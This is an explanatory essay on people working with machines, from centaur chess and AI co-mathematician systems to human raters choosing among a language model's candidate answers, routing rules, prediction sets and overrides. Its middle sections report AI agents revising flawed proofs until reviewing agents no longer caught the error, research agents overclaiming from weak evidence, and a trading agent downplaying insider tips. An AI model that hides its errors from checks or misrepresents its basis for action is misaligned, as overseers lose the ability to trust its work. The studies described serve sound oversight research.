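At move 23, almost every engine ranked h3 first, a one-square pawn advance on the edge of the board, but the team played 23.Qe3. They reasoned that Dobrov's only sensible plan was to advance his central pawns, and that after the queen move he would first have to put his own queen on a worse square. Dobrov moved his queen, and the team then played h3 at move 24. At move 27, Fritz 8 still rated Black as slightly better. By move 34, according to Stephen, almost any engine would have shown a forced win for White. Dobrov resigned after move 58, and a draw in the fourth game gave ZackS the match by 2½ to 1½.

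ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) recounts a similar game from the quarter-finals, in which the spectators' engines favoured a rook move to e1. ZackS first moved the other rook to g5 and played the move to e1 three moves later, when the commentator thought it was much stronger. In both games, the team's plan changed the timing of the engines' move.

Neither game shows that the team's choice was better than the engines'. Stephen thought Dobrov's position might already have been lost at move 18, in which case 23.h3 would probably have won too.

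### Testing Kasparov's conclusion

Kasparov had long promoted people and machines playing as partners, an idea he describes in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010). He saw the ZackS victory as a lesson about method. In the passage quoted in Los Thunderlads' *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess*, he concludes that "weak human + machine + better process" beat a strong computer alone and, more remarkably in his view, a strong human with a machine and an inferior process.

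The first comparison has some support from the main tournament, where several entries had much more powerful hardware. Two came from the Hydra project, whose machines used special chess hardware. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) gives these results:

| Entry | Human involvement | Hardware | Score from 8 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZackS | Two amateurs | Three personal computers | 6½ |
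| Dieb Fritz | None | A four-processor server | 5 |
| Hydra Scylla | Some intervention | 32 processors | 4 |
| Hydra Chimera | None | 16 processors | 3½ |

More processors did not guarantee a better result, but eight games is a small sample, and the Hydra team had installed a new version of Scylla two days before the event without fully testing it.

ZackS is the only evidence for the second comparison. Six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players with computers, and before the final, ChessBase concluded that a grandmaster with a computer was the strongest combination. Other amateurs with engines did less well, including Konstantin Orfenov, who played on a computer borrowed from work and scored 3 points out of 8.

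Luck is unlikely to explain ZackS's whole run. The team scored 12½ points from 15 games in the qualifier and main tournament. An average entrant that drew half its games and won and lost the rest equally often would have about one chance in 6,000 of doing so well. The final is much weaker evidence, since three of its four games were drawn. If two equal teams drew half their games on average, each would have a 36 per cent chance of winning a four-game match.

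Even if luck is ruled out, ZackS had not only a good process but also extensive opening preparation, which put the two men ahead on the clock in the decisive game, and unusual experience with engines. Kasparov's phrase "weak human" fits their chess ratings, but a person with 10,000 engine games behind him was hardly a beginner at this kind of chess. Separating the effects of these advantages would take many teams, some with the process but no preparation and others with the reverse.

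### What larger samples show

The computer scientist Kenneth Regan, in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, looked at the quality of moves instead of match results. He compared 850 performances from the eight PAL/CSS tournaments of 2005 to 2008 with almost the same number by computers playing alone in those years. Each performance contained at least 100 moves. The engine Stockfish 4, released in 2013, analysed them all, and Regan ranked the performances in two main ways:

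- *move-matching*, the percentage of moves that were also Stockfish's first choice;
- *average error*, how much worse the moves were than Stockfish's choice, on average, by Stockfish's own evaluation.

If the two groups had been equally good, about half of the top performances would have come from freestyle. Freestyle supplied 85 of the top 100 by move-matching, but slightly less than half by average error.

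The two measures can disagree because move-matching doesn't measure the size of the mistakes. Suppose one team matches Stockfish on 70 moves out of 100 and loses 0.2 pawns on each of the other 30, for an average error of 0.06 pawns per move. A second team matches on 60 moves but loses 0.1 pawns on each of the other 40, so its average error is lower, at 0.04.

The comparison probably put freestyle at a slight disadvantage. Many of the best computer results on average error came from a series of matches with longer thinking times than the freestyle events allowed. The freestyle group also included programs that played without human help, such as Hydra Chimera. Regan's figures therefore fit the view that human direction helped, but they do not establish it. They also do not separate teams that guided the search from teams that chose a good engine and followed it.

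Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*, asked whether good chess players also make good centaur players. Shoresh and Loewenstein cited the study on this question; it was first published online in 2022. It follows 112 players across ordinary, centaur and engine tournaments. In engine tournaments, people select and tune the engines but do not intervene during games.

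In ordinary chess, a player rated about 183 points higher was some 22 percentage points more likely to win. In 905 centaur games, the player's own chess rating had no detectable effect on winning and only a negligible one on avoiding losses. The opponent's rating still made a small difference, about a tenth as large as in ordinary chess. Krakowski and colleagues also found no evidence that a higher-rated engine helped, probably because everyone could get a strong engine cheaply or for free.

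Past success in centaur tournaments predicted further success. A player whose record was one standard deviation better was about 7.6 percentage points more likely to win. This record was unrelated to the player's chess rating, so it appears to measure a separate skill. Players who had used a wider range of engines also lost fewer centaur games, which fits Cramton and Stephen's emphasis on knowing their engines.

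These findings support Kasparov to the extent that a high chess rating did not bring success in centaur chess. However, centaur results reflect everything a player contributed, including selecting and tuning the engine and building an opening database, as well as directing the search. Players also chose which tournaments to enter, and strong players increasingly avoided centaur chess in later years, although Krakowski and colleagues found the same pattern of results when they looked only at 2005 to 2008.

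### Whether three candidates are enough

ZackS usually compared three candidates or fewer. In *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026) studied how many moves people think of on their own and whether their first idea is the best. The Take-the-First theory predicts that experienced people do well by thinking of only a few options and keeping the first, because a longer list mostly adds worse options.

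In the study, 92 club-level players looked at four positions. For each one, they had 15 seconds to name a move, 45 seconds to add other candidates, and four minutes to calculate and choose a final move. They were not allowed to use engines. On average they produced 2.2 options, and in 37 per cent of cases their final choice was the first move they had named. Expert ratings showed no clear difference in quality between the first move and the later ones.

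An earlier study by Medvegy and colleagues, with 34 players who were stronger on average, found that quality fell from the first option to the third. The value of the first idea may therefore depend on the player's strength. In Raab and colleagues' sample, players with higher ratings generally generated more options, although the researchers had expected them to generate fewer.

For amateurs like Cramton and Stephen, this is a reason to have an engine test two or three ideas instead of automatically following the first. It doesn't show that three is the right number, because the study didn't assign some players a short list and others a long one. Raab and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 50 studies of choice in general, in which more options sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

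An unaided player spends minutes calculating a weak candidate move, but an engine can often refute it in seconds. With an engine, leaving out a good move is therefore usually a worse mistake than including a weak one.

### How mathematicians steer an AI system

Mathematicians must also choose where to look, but nobody can list the legal moves in mathematical research. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn et al., 2026) describes a Google system in which a coordinating agent talks to a mathematician and divides the work among other agents. One example is a variant of the moving sofa problem, where the goal is to find the largest flat shape that can get around right-angled corners to both the left and the right. The mathematician wants an upper bound, an area that no such shape can exceed.

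1. The mathematician uploads a paper on the problem. The coordinating agent asks which variant to work on, and whether any new bound will do or the aim is to prove that the best known shape cannot be improved.
2. The agent drafts a research question and a list of goals. The mathematician corrects the wording and approves them before the work begins.
3. Other agents review the literature and write the software for computing a bound. Once the software is ready, another agent starts the search.
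4. The search runs into too many cases. A reviewing agent keeps rejecting the code, so the coordinating agent reports the failure and asks the mathematician for a better pruning strategy.
5. The mathematician suggests a rule, based on topology, for discarding whole groups of cases. The mathematician also asks for new lines of work on other ways to bound the area while the existing work continues.
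6. The agents write reports with notes in the margin that say where each idea came from, including the mathematician's rule. A report stays marked as unfinished unless every reviewing agent approves it.

In steps 4 and 5 the mathematician decides where to direct the machine's plentiful computing power, as ZackS did in chess. *MathCoPilot* (2026) describes a similar division of labour, in which the mathematician controls the overall direction of the proof and the agents work on its parts. They share an editable plan, a flowchart that marks each part as open, in progress or verified.

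The sofa example illustrates the design but gives no new bound. Better evidence comes from mathematicians who used the system for their own research. Marc Lackenby gave it an open problem about finite groups. A group can be described by a set of generators and a list of equations between them, called relations. The problem is whether every finite group has a description in which removing any one relation would make the group infinite. The system set up one line of work to prove this and another to disprove it.

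A reviewing agent found a gap in one of the agents' attempted proofs and marked it incorrect. Lackenby read it anyway, saw a clever strategy in it, and realised he knew how to fill the gap. With his correction, the system wrote a complete proof that the answer is yes. His contribution was to see that a failed attempt, which pruning would have discarded, was worth continuing. He concluded that the system works best when the user knows the field.

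Another mathematician, Gergely Bérczi, started with a written briefing that included a promising approach suggested by his earlier experiments with a different AI system. The agents then produced claimed proofs of two of his conjectures, which people were still checking when the paper came out. Semon Rezchikov, also a mathematician, used the system partly to rule out an idea that he said he could easily have spent a week on otherwise.

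Zheng and colleagues selected these successes, and they acknowledge that other users found the system less effective. None of the cases includes a comparison with the mathematician working alone or the agents unsteered. But the paper warns directly about leaving strategy to the agents. When they met an unexpected difficulty during hours of independent work, they were far worse than a human at judging what to do next. Sometimes they revised a flawed argument until the reviewing agents could no longer find the error, which also made it harder for people to spot.

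### Agents that set their own direction

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested what AI agents do without human direction. They used the central research questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resemble the data it was built for.

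For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for use of the model, and separate funds for experiments. It could search the web and start other agents. The researchers who wrote the original papers posed the questions without hinting at promising approaches, and later graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People handled logistics, extended a deadline and asked for clearer writing, but did none of the engineering. The original authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

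The agents started with hypotheses similar to the human authors' first ones but abandoned them too quickly. The agent working on personas had set aside 42 hours for exploration and settled on one method after 5. The agent working on tables considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, with 110 hours left before the original deadline. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. One of the human authors, Viet Nguyen, called this a "huge leap" from a few unsuccessful attempts.

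The agents pruned their hypotheses on weak evidence, using small, artificial or hand-picked datasets that can easily miss a real effect. If a test detects a working method only 30 per cent of the time, an agent that trusts the test will discard that method 70 per cent of the time. The agents also began with their most ambitious ideas, so each hasty rejection left them with something less interesting.

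Other AI systems repeatedly reviewed the two agents' drafts, and the reviewing agent built into the set-up never recommended acceptance. The reviews included many of the criticisms that the human experts later made, but listed them among minor complaints. The agents responded by adding qualifications and narrowing their claims, and neither started again with a new approach. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

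A second run of the question about tables used GPT-5.6 Sol with different software and had a similar result. This agent did find a dataset with real changes in it, but it used up its budget in just over two days, mostly on trying hypotheses, and had little left to test its best candidate properly.

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Either fact could have made them harsher. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They published the expert reviews so that others could judge for themselves. Two questions are a small sample, and the group plans further runs with newer models.

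For these two questions, then, the machine did competent engineering but made poor choices when left to set the strategy. The runs don't show whether a human director would have rescued the projects, because none included one. Lackenby's experience suggests how a director might have done so. He read a rejected draft and knew which objection mattered and how to answer it, whereas the agents treated serious and trivial objections much alike.

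## Picking from a list of candidate answers

A person who steers a machine's search affects which candidates it finds, but someone still has to pick one of them. Many programs leave that step to the user by showing several answers at once. If the user has to take an answer from the list, the result depends on two probabilities:

accuracy = P(the right answer is on the list) × P(the person picks it, given that it is there)

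A longer list can only raise the first probability, but it often lowers the second, because each added wrong answer may look convincing. The table gives invented figures for a doctor choosing from a diagnostic program's list.

| Candidates on the list | Right answer is on the list | Doctor picks it when it is there | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 100% | 70% |
| 2 | 82% | 90% | 74% |
| 3 | 88% | 82% | 72% |
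| 5 | 93% | 75% | 70% |
| 10 | 96% | 68% | 65% |

With one candidate, the doctor has no choice to make, so her accuracy is the same as the program's. Adding a second candidate raises accuracy, and each one after that lowers it. For three candidates to do at least as well as two, she would have to pick correctly at least 84 per cent of the time when the right answer is on the list (0.738 / 0.88), but she does so only 82 per cent of the time.

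Althöfer's 3-Hirn rules confined him to two programs' moves in this way. Most software lets the user reject the whole list, which adds a second route to the right answer:

accuracy = c × p + (1 − c) × r

Here c is the probability that the list contains the right answer, p is the probability that the person gives the right answer when it is listed, and r is the probability that the person finds the right answer when it is not listed. Allowing people to give an answer that is not on the list lowers p, because they will sometimes do so when the right answer is listed.

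### A test with 3,957 questions

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested how such a list affects the people who use it. The researchers assembled 3,957 questions from eight datasets, many of them about judging the behaviour of AI systems. The task in Liar's Bench is to judge whether an AI assistant's final message is deceptive. In SafeAgentBench it is to decide whether a household robot should carry out or refuse an instruction, and in Attune it is to identify which of two replies a user preferred. Other datasets test factual knowledge and reasoning. The researchers kept only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70 per cent, because people have little to correct when a machine is nearly always right.

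The researchers recruited raters through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and analysed 35,613 answers from 416 of them. At least three people answered each question in each of three conditions: alone, with a list of candidates, and with the question split into parts. The researchers treated the most common answer among three raters as the answer of a "committee".

In the list condition, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed three candidates, or fewer if some were duplicates, and gave a short reason for each. Raters saw the candidates in random order, without the model's confidence. Shi and colleagues chose this design because ranking candidates and showing confidence can encourage people to defer to the leading answer.

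### Opportunity, risk and the oracle

Before looking at the list, Shi and colleagues compared Sonnet's own answers with those of committees that had no help. The table shows the share of all questions in each category.

| | Machine right | Machine wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee right | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
| Committee wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

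Switching from the machine's answer to the human committee's would correct an error on 12.7 per cent of questions (the *opportunity*) and replace a right answer with a wrong one on 15.5 per cent (the *risk*).

An *oracle* is an imaginary selector that picks a correct answer whenever either source gives one. It would score 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0 per cent or, starting from the committee's score, 62.5 + 15.5 = 78.0 per cent. Its gain over the better source therefore equals the smaller of opportunity and risk, here 12.7 points.

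The two accuracy figures alone could not have shown this, because an oracle choosing between the machine and the committee would have gained almost nothing if both had failed on the same questions.

Pairing a model with a committee was more useful than pairing it with a second model. On the questions held back for testing, an oracle choosing between Sonnet and Google's Gemini 3 Flash would score 74.9 per cent, while one choosing between either model and the committee would score 78.1 or 79.1 per cent, depending on the model. The committees were slightly less accurate than either model, but they shared fewer mistakes with the models than the models shared with each other.

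### How the list changed the raters' answers

With the list, the committees' overall accuracy barely changed, but they corrected far fewer of the machine's errors.

| | Without the list | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| Committee accuracy where the machine is right | 76.3% | 83.6% |
| Committee accuracy where the machine is wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Committee accuracy overall | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Opportunity | 12.7% | 7.1% |
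| Oracle | 78.0% | 72.4% |

The opportunity for correction is the machine's error rate (34.7%) multiplied by the committees' accuracy on those errors (20.6%), which gives 7.1%. The list removed more than two-fifths of the corrections that the committees could have supplied. Anyone who checked only overall accuracy would have seen a drop of less than a percentage point.

The loss of accuracy matters most where a mistake is dangerous. When raters had the list, their accuracy on detailed but unsafe plans for the household robot fell from 89.7 to 81.2 per cent. Their accuracy on safe plans rose, so they had become more willing to let the robot proceed.

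When Sonnet's top-ranked candidate was wrong and another candidate was right, only 11 per cent of the raters who chose from the list picked the right one on Liar's Bench, and 16 per cent did on Attune. Each question in both datasets has two possible answers, so random guessing would have been right about half the time.

The raters could not see which candidate the model ranked first. The reasons probably revealed it, because a model gives better arguments for its preferred answer. In one Liar's Bench question, a trading agent buys shares after repeated insider tips. In its report to the manager, the agent mentions the tips but denies acting on them directly. The dataset labels the report as not deceptive because it discloses the tips, and all three unassisted raters agreed.

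The list offered "yes, deceptive", with the reason that the agent was trying to obscure the basis for the trade, and "no", with the reason that it had made a partial disclosure. All three raters who saw the list chose "yes", the machine's preferred answer, but they were less confident than the unassisted raters.

The list can also fail because the right answer is missing. The list lowered accuracy by 26.3 points on FACTS, a dataset of questions that require looking things up. The model that wrote the candidates could not search the web, so many lists may have contained only wrong answers. But the list raised accuracy by more than 30 points on a small dataset about when laws and medical guidance treat groups of people differently. Unassisted raters had done badly on that dataset, and Sonnet was usually right.

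### Splitting the question into parts

In the third condition, the rater and Gemini divided the work on each question. Gemini broke the question into smaller ones and answered each several times, using the agreement among its answers to measure its confidence. It filled in the answers it was confident about, which the rater could edit, and left the others blank. Gemini then either split the unresolved parts further or combined the answers into a final response for the rater to review.

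Overall accuracy rose from 62.5 to 64.5 per cent, but accuracy fell from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent where Gemini's own answer was wrong. The work was often divided in name only. On CulturalBench, a dataset about customs in different countries, Gemini answered 96 per cent of the parts. In 86.5 per cent of sessions it left nothing blank, and the rater mostly reviewed its work.

One FACTS question asked for a Danish film director born exactly 24 years after a certain kind of Danish musician and 60 years after a Danish film producer. The answer was Nicolas Winding Refn. Gemini had found him working alone, as had one of the three unassisted raters. The assisted raters saw only Gemini's answers to the parts of the question. Each started from a different filled-in fact about an early film producer and reached a different wrong director. The correct name had appeared in one rater's first round as an uncertain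 suggestion but was rejected in later steps.

### Rules for choosing between person and machine

Another approach is to collect the human and machine answers separately and let a rule decide which to use. This is called *routing*. A routing rule has this accuracy:

P(machine right) + P(rule picks the human and only the human is right) − P(rule picks the human and only the machine is right)

Like the managers of the simulated chess teams, a rule therefore improves on the machine only if it corrects more errors than it introduces.

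Shi and colleagues tested three main rules:

- take whichever answer has the higher confidence, after adjusting both scales to match past accuracy;
- take the human answer when the machine's confidence falls below a fixed threshold;
- predict from both confidence scores how likely each source is to be right, and take the likelier one.

They combined these rules with different datasets, confidence measures, adjustment methods and forms of assistance, which gave 260 configurations. For each configuration they counted only the rule that did best on the test questions, which biased the result in routing's favor. Even so, the best rule scored on average 0.3 points below the better single source.

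Some combinations did help. Using the answer from whichever was more confident, Sonnet or the unassisted committee, scored 67.9 per cent across all the test questions, compared with 67.0 for Sonnet alone. An oracle would have scored 79.1.

The rules failed mainly because confidence was a weak guide to who was right. A randomly chosen right answer from Sonnet had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 73 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50. The figure was 68 per cent for Gemini and 64 per cent for agreement within the human committees. On unsafe household tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer five times out of five on 39 questions that the committee got right, so the rule based on higher confidence kept Sonnet's answer. With Gemini, the rule that predicted each source's accuracy always chose the machine, so it missed all 418 test questions on which only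 the committee was right.

Shi and colleagues also used a language model to assign each question to a person or the machine, based on its text and on patterns from an earlier study of where people do better. This method scored about one point below the machine alone on average, a difference that could be due to chance.

Showing people the machine's list of answers can lead them to make a mistake on a case that was rightly sent to them. In the insider-trading question, the machine's confidence was low enough that the threshold rule sent the case to the committee. An unassisted committee would have answered correctly, but the committee that had seen the list repeated the machine's mistake.

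### Could different raters explain the result?

Shi and colleagues point out that the comparison between conditions is observational. They ran the conditions in separate studies between July and August 2026, and their records do not show that they assigned people at random. The raters who saw the list may therefore have differed in other ways from those who worked alone.

The raters with the list did worse only where the machine was wrong, and better where it was right. A simple difference in ability would not explain this, because weaker raters should do worse on all kinds of questions. But a group that was less careful, or more inclined to trust machines, could have produced this pattern.

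On CulturalBench, the software that read the answers at first discarded 25.8 per cent of those from unassisted raters because of their format, but almost none from raters in the subtask condition. This error accounted for most of the subtask method's apparent advantage on that dataset until the researchers corrected it. The study also cannot show whether lists are better or worse than subtasks, because Sonnet wrote all the lists and Gemini wrote all the subtasks.

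*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier test of similar methods by a team that included some of the same researchers. They used 1,886 questions, more than 420 raters and a different model, GPT-5-mini. On the 952 test questions used for routing, the machine scored 68.9 per cent and the human majority 49.9 per cent. The opportunity was 8.9 per cent, so an oracle would score about 78 per cent.

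The best routing rule scored 69.3 per cent, a gain of 0.4 points, or about four questions. Xu and colleagues say that their study was too small to detect such a gain reliably. People scored 19 points below the machine, so a rule had to be very selective about when to use a person's answer to gain anything. The best rules used the machine's answer on more than nine questions in ten.

Xu and colleagues also showed people the machine's two most likely answers, with explanations, on questions where its confidence was lowest. Human accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, just above the machine's 37.7. It rose by 17.4 points on questions the machine had right and by a statistically non-significant 5.3 points on those it had wrong. About two-thirds of the total gain therefore came from people adopting the machine's right answers (0.377 × 17.4 = 6.6 of the 9.9 points).

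Unlike the later study, this one found no sign that the list made people worse at correcting the machine. Unassisted raters had found few right answers on these hard questions, so the list had less room to lower accuracy. The raters also tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right. Randomising the order can prevent the machine's top answer from always benefiting from being listed first, but the later results suggest that the problem persists even then.

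The earlier subtask method had a different fault on questions about deception, where it brought no improvement. In one kind of case, GPT-5-mini split a conversation into questions about gardening advice, none of them about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. Shi and colleagues tried to prevent this by making the model state the overall objective first.

### Sets that the person may not leave

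A list can also be binding. In *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022) proposed that a machine should narrow the possible answers to a set and require the person to choose from it, so that the person doesn't have to judge when to trust the machine. Their evidence came from simulations.

The method for building the set, *conformal prediction*, makes it longer when the machine is unsure. For a program that sorts pictures into 16 categories, it works like this:

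1. The program gives every category a score between 0 and 1 for each picture. A higher score means that the program considers the category more likely.
2. The designer takes pictures with known categories that the program has not learned from, say 120 of them. For each, the designer computes 1 minus the score of the true category, so a large number means that the program was badly wrong.
3. The designer decides how often the set may miss the right answer. This rate is called α. With α = 0.1, the designer sorts the 120 numbers from smallest to largest and takes the 109th, because 121 × 0.9 = 108.9, rounded up. Suppose it is 0.93.
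4. For a new picture, the set includes every category for which 1 minus the score is at most 0.93, which means a score of at least 0.07.

If the program scores a blurred picture as dog 0.55, bear 0.25 and cat 0.12, with all other categories below 0.07, the person must choose from a list of dog, bear and cat. If it scores a clear picture as dog 0.97, the list contains only "dog" and the person has no choice.

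The guarantee applies to the first factor in the list identity. Over many pictures of the same kind, the set will contain the right category about 90 per cent of the time, and using more pictures in step 2 brings the rate closer to 90 per cent. In the remaining cases, a person who must choose from the set will be wrong. The guarantee does not cover any single picture or whether the person will choose well. It also depends on new pictures resembling those in step 2 and on the known categories of the step 2 pictures being correct.

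*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) tested the design on 2,751 people, who made 194,407 choices about distorted photographs. People on their own were right 76.0 per cent of the time, and the program was right 84.8 per cent of the time. When the set contained the right category, people did better with shorter sets, except on easy pictures, where length hardly mattered. This supports the assumption behind the falling middle column in the doctor's table.

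The researchers also compared a strict version, in which people had to choose from the set, with a lenient one, in which they could choose "Other" and name a category outside it. The strict version gave higher accuracy across the whole useful range of α. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez explain that, under the lenient version, people failed to give a right answer that was in the set more often than they found one that wasn't. These failures are only a loose measure of the harm done by the extra freedom, since people also choose wrongly when they must choose from the set, so the direct comparison of accuracy is stronger evidence.

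The designer still has to find the best α, and testing every value on people would be slow. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez shorten the search by assuming that anyone who picks the right answer from a set of six would also have picked it from a smaller set that still contained it, and that anyone who misses it among six would also have missed it in a longer set. They can therefore use one person's answer to infer what would have happened under at least half of the settings still untested. Nobody can check this assumption directly, because a person can see a given picture for the first time only once. When the researchers scrambled their data to violate the assumption, the α they found gave accuracy only 3.8 per cent below the best available.

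The study used one picture-sorting task and no specialists, so it doesn't show that doctors would gain from the same restriction. A binding set also leads some people to give wrong answers in cases they would have got right alone. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) calls these errors harm and gives a method for keeping their average rate below a chosen limit. If the set misses the right answer in 5 cases out of 100, and the person would have found it unaided in 3 of those, the harm is at least 3 per cent. Reducing harm usually requires longer sets, which make choosing harder.

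Binding sets are least promising where the machine's confidence doesn't indicate whether its answer is right. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right and wrong answers about deception. In such cases, a conformal set can keep its guarantee only by including more answers. For a yes-or-no question, the set would contain both answers, which doesn't help the person choose.

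### Narrowing the choices in a sequence of decisions

In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) extended the binding set to tasks in which each decision affects the next. They had 1,600 people play a total of 16,000 rounds of a game about containing a wildfire. The map shows healthy, burning and burnt tiles, and at each step the player selects a burning tile to deal with. An AI agent trained on the game fades out the tiles the player may not select.

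The agent assigns a value to every possible action, and the system rescales these values so that the best is 1 and the worst is 0. The player can then choose any action whose value is within ε of the best. For example, if the rescaled values are 1.00, 0.93, 0.88 and 0, and ε is 0.10, the player can choose either of the first two actions. Raising ε widens the choice, from only the highest-valued action at ε = 0 to every action at ε = 1.

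The system also adds a small random bonus to every action except the best. A bonus of 0.03 would lift the third action to 0.91 and into the set. The bonuses are meant to make the players' average results change smoothly with ε. If one value of ε gives poor results, nearby values can't be much better, so the researchers can drop that whole range. They test the middle of each range, discard ranges whose results fall too far behind, split the others in half and repeat.

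This procedure's mathematical guarantee is about finding a good ε. Unlike a conformal set, the action set has no guaranteed rate of containing the best action.

Players with the narrowed choices scored about 30 per cent higher than players on their own, a large augmentation, and more than 2 per cent higher than the AI agent, a small synergy. Straitouri and colleagues had to tune ε on whole games played by people, so the chosen value reflects the mistakes that players make later in a game. The strong chess engine in Shoresh and Loewenstein's simulated teams did not allow for such mistakes when it picked moves that its weaker partners could not follow up.

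The gain over the agent also suggests that the players knew or noticed something useful that its values did not reflect. Straitouri and colleagues give the example of a doctor who has talked with the patient, while the machine has only the record. A binding set lets the doctor use that knowledge to choose among the actions the machine rates highly, but not to pick one it rates poorly.

### Advice without a right answer

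Many questions people ask an AI adviser have no single right answer to pick from a list. A shopkeeper who asks how to increase sales may receive a dozen suggestions. Some would suit other shops better, and she may not learn which ones for months.

In a field trial reported in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis and colleagues gave a randomly chosen group of small-business owners in Kenya access to an AI adviser built on a language model. On average, the adviser had no detectable effect on business results. Owners whose businesses were already doing well improved their results, while those with weaker businesses did worse than they would have without it.

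Otis and colleagues attribute the difference to how owners chose among the adviser's suggestions and carried them out. On this account, stronger owners recognise the advice that fits their business, while weaker ones spend money or time on advice that doesn't. Random assignment supports the finding that access to the adviser helped stronger owners and hurt weaker ones. But it does not establish why, because the stronger owners may also have had more money, staff or customers to make the same suggestion work.

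## When overriding a recommendation helps

People who must choose from a machine's candidates can't override it, but most workplaces allow overrides. A bail judge can detain someone whom the software recommends releasing, and a retail buyer can keep a product that the software recommends dropping. The effect of overriding depends on which cases people override, because the machine's recommendation stands in the rest.

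### The override test

Overrides improve the result only if the person is right more often than the machine would have been on the overridden cases. Opportunity and risk were counted earlier over all cases, but here they matter only for the overridden ones.

In a hypothetical example, a program advises a doctor whether to scan each of 1,000 patients for a blood clot. Its advice is right for 880 of them. The doctor overrides it for 100 patients.

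| Program's advice | Overrides | Doctor right | Program right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan | 60 | 45 | 15 |
| Don't scan | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 55 | 45 |

The overrides correct 55 errors and introduce 45, so the number of right decisions rises from 880 to 890. Even this small gain took considerable skill, because 100 recommendations chosen at random would have included only about 12 errors. If the doctor had picked out cases where the program was wrong 40 per cent of the time, more than three times its usual error rate, her overrides would still have introduced more errors than they corrected.

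This count treats a missed clot and an unnecessary scan as equally bad. When the doctor refuses scans that the program advised, she avoids 45 unnecessary ones and misses 15 clots. When she orders scans against its advice, she finds 10 clots and adds 30 unnecessary scans. Her overrides therefore lead to 15 fewer unnecessary scans but 5 more missed clots. If a missed clot is as bad as r unnecessary scans, then:

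net benefit = 15 − 5r

The benefit is +10 at r = 1, zero at r = 3, and −85 at r = 20. At r = 20, the 40 overrides that were mostly wrong add 10 × 20 − 30 = 170 to the benefit, while the 60 that were mostly right subtract 15 × 20 − 45 = 255.

For a single case, let p be the probability that the machine is wrong. Overriding pays if

p × cost of the machine's error > (1 − p) × cost of the person's error.

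With r = 20, the doctor should order a scan against the program's advice if she thinks the advice has more than about a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. She should refuse a scan it advises only if she is more than 95 per cent sure the advice is wrong.

### Private information and noise

People disagree with machines for good and bad reasons. *Private information* is anything relevant that the person knows and the machine doesn't, such as a patient's remark that her calf has swollen since yesterday. *Noise* is variation in a person's judgement that is unrelated to the case. It includes the effects of mood and irrelevant cues, and inconsistency, where the same person would decide the same case differently next week. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, give the example of a judge swayed by whether the local football team won.

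One override can contain both. Suppose a manager corrects a sales forecast, and the correction is the sum of private information, I, and noise, N, which are independent and average zero. Without the correction, the forecast misses I. With it, the forecast includes I but is off by N. Measured by average squared error, the corrections help if

variance of N < variance of I.

If the facts the manager knows typically change sales by 20 units and noise typically changes his forecast by 30, the variances are 400 and 900. His corrections then add more error than they remove, so they make the forecasts worse even though they contain real information.

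### When the other outcome stays hidden

To judge whether an override helped, we need to know what would have happened if the person had followed the machine. This is easy for a sales forecast, because anyone can compare the person's forecast and the machine's with actual sales. But a firm never learns how a rejected applicant would have performed, and a court never learns whether a detained defendant would have come back for trial.

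Angelova and colleagues studied bail judges in a large city in the eastern United States. These judges decide whether people charged with crimes should wait for trial in jail. By law, they may consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning that the defendant fails to appear in court or is arrested for a new crime.

Suppose the software would release 100 defendants, and a judge releases 80 of them, of whom 10 commit misconduct. The software's misconduct rate would have been 10 per cent if none of the other 20 had done so, and 30 per cent if all of them had. When Angelova and colleagues applied bounds of this kind to the real data, they found that the share of judges who did worse than the software could be anywhere from 0 to 98 per cent.

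They obtained a more useful estimate from the way the court assigns its judges. Judges work rotating shifts, so it is close to chance which of them a defendant faces, and strict and lenient judges see similar people. The method has four steps:

1. Take all defendants whose risk score is at or below some cut-off.
2. For each judge, find the share of this group that the judge released and the misconduct rate among those released.
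3. Fit a line through the judges' results and extend it to a release rate of 100 per cent. If judges who release 80 per cent see 12 per cent misconduct and those who release 90 per cent see 13 per cent, the line reaches 14 per cent. This estimates what would happen if the software released everyone up to the cut-off.
4. Repeat this for other cut-offs, and compare each judge with the software at the judge's own release rate.

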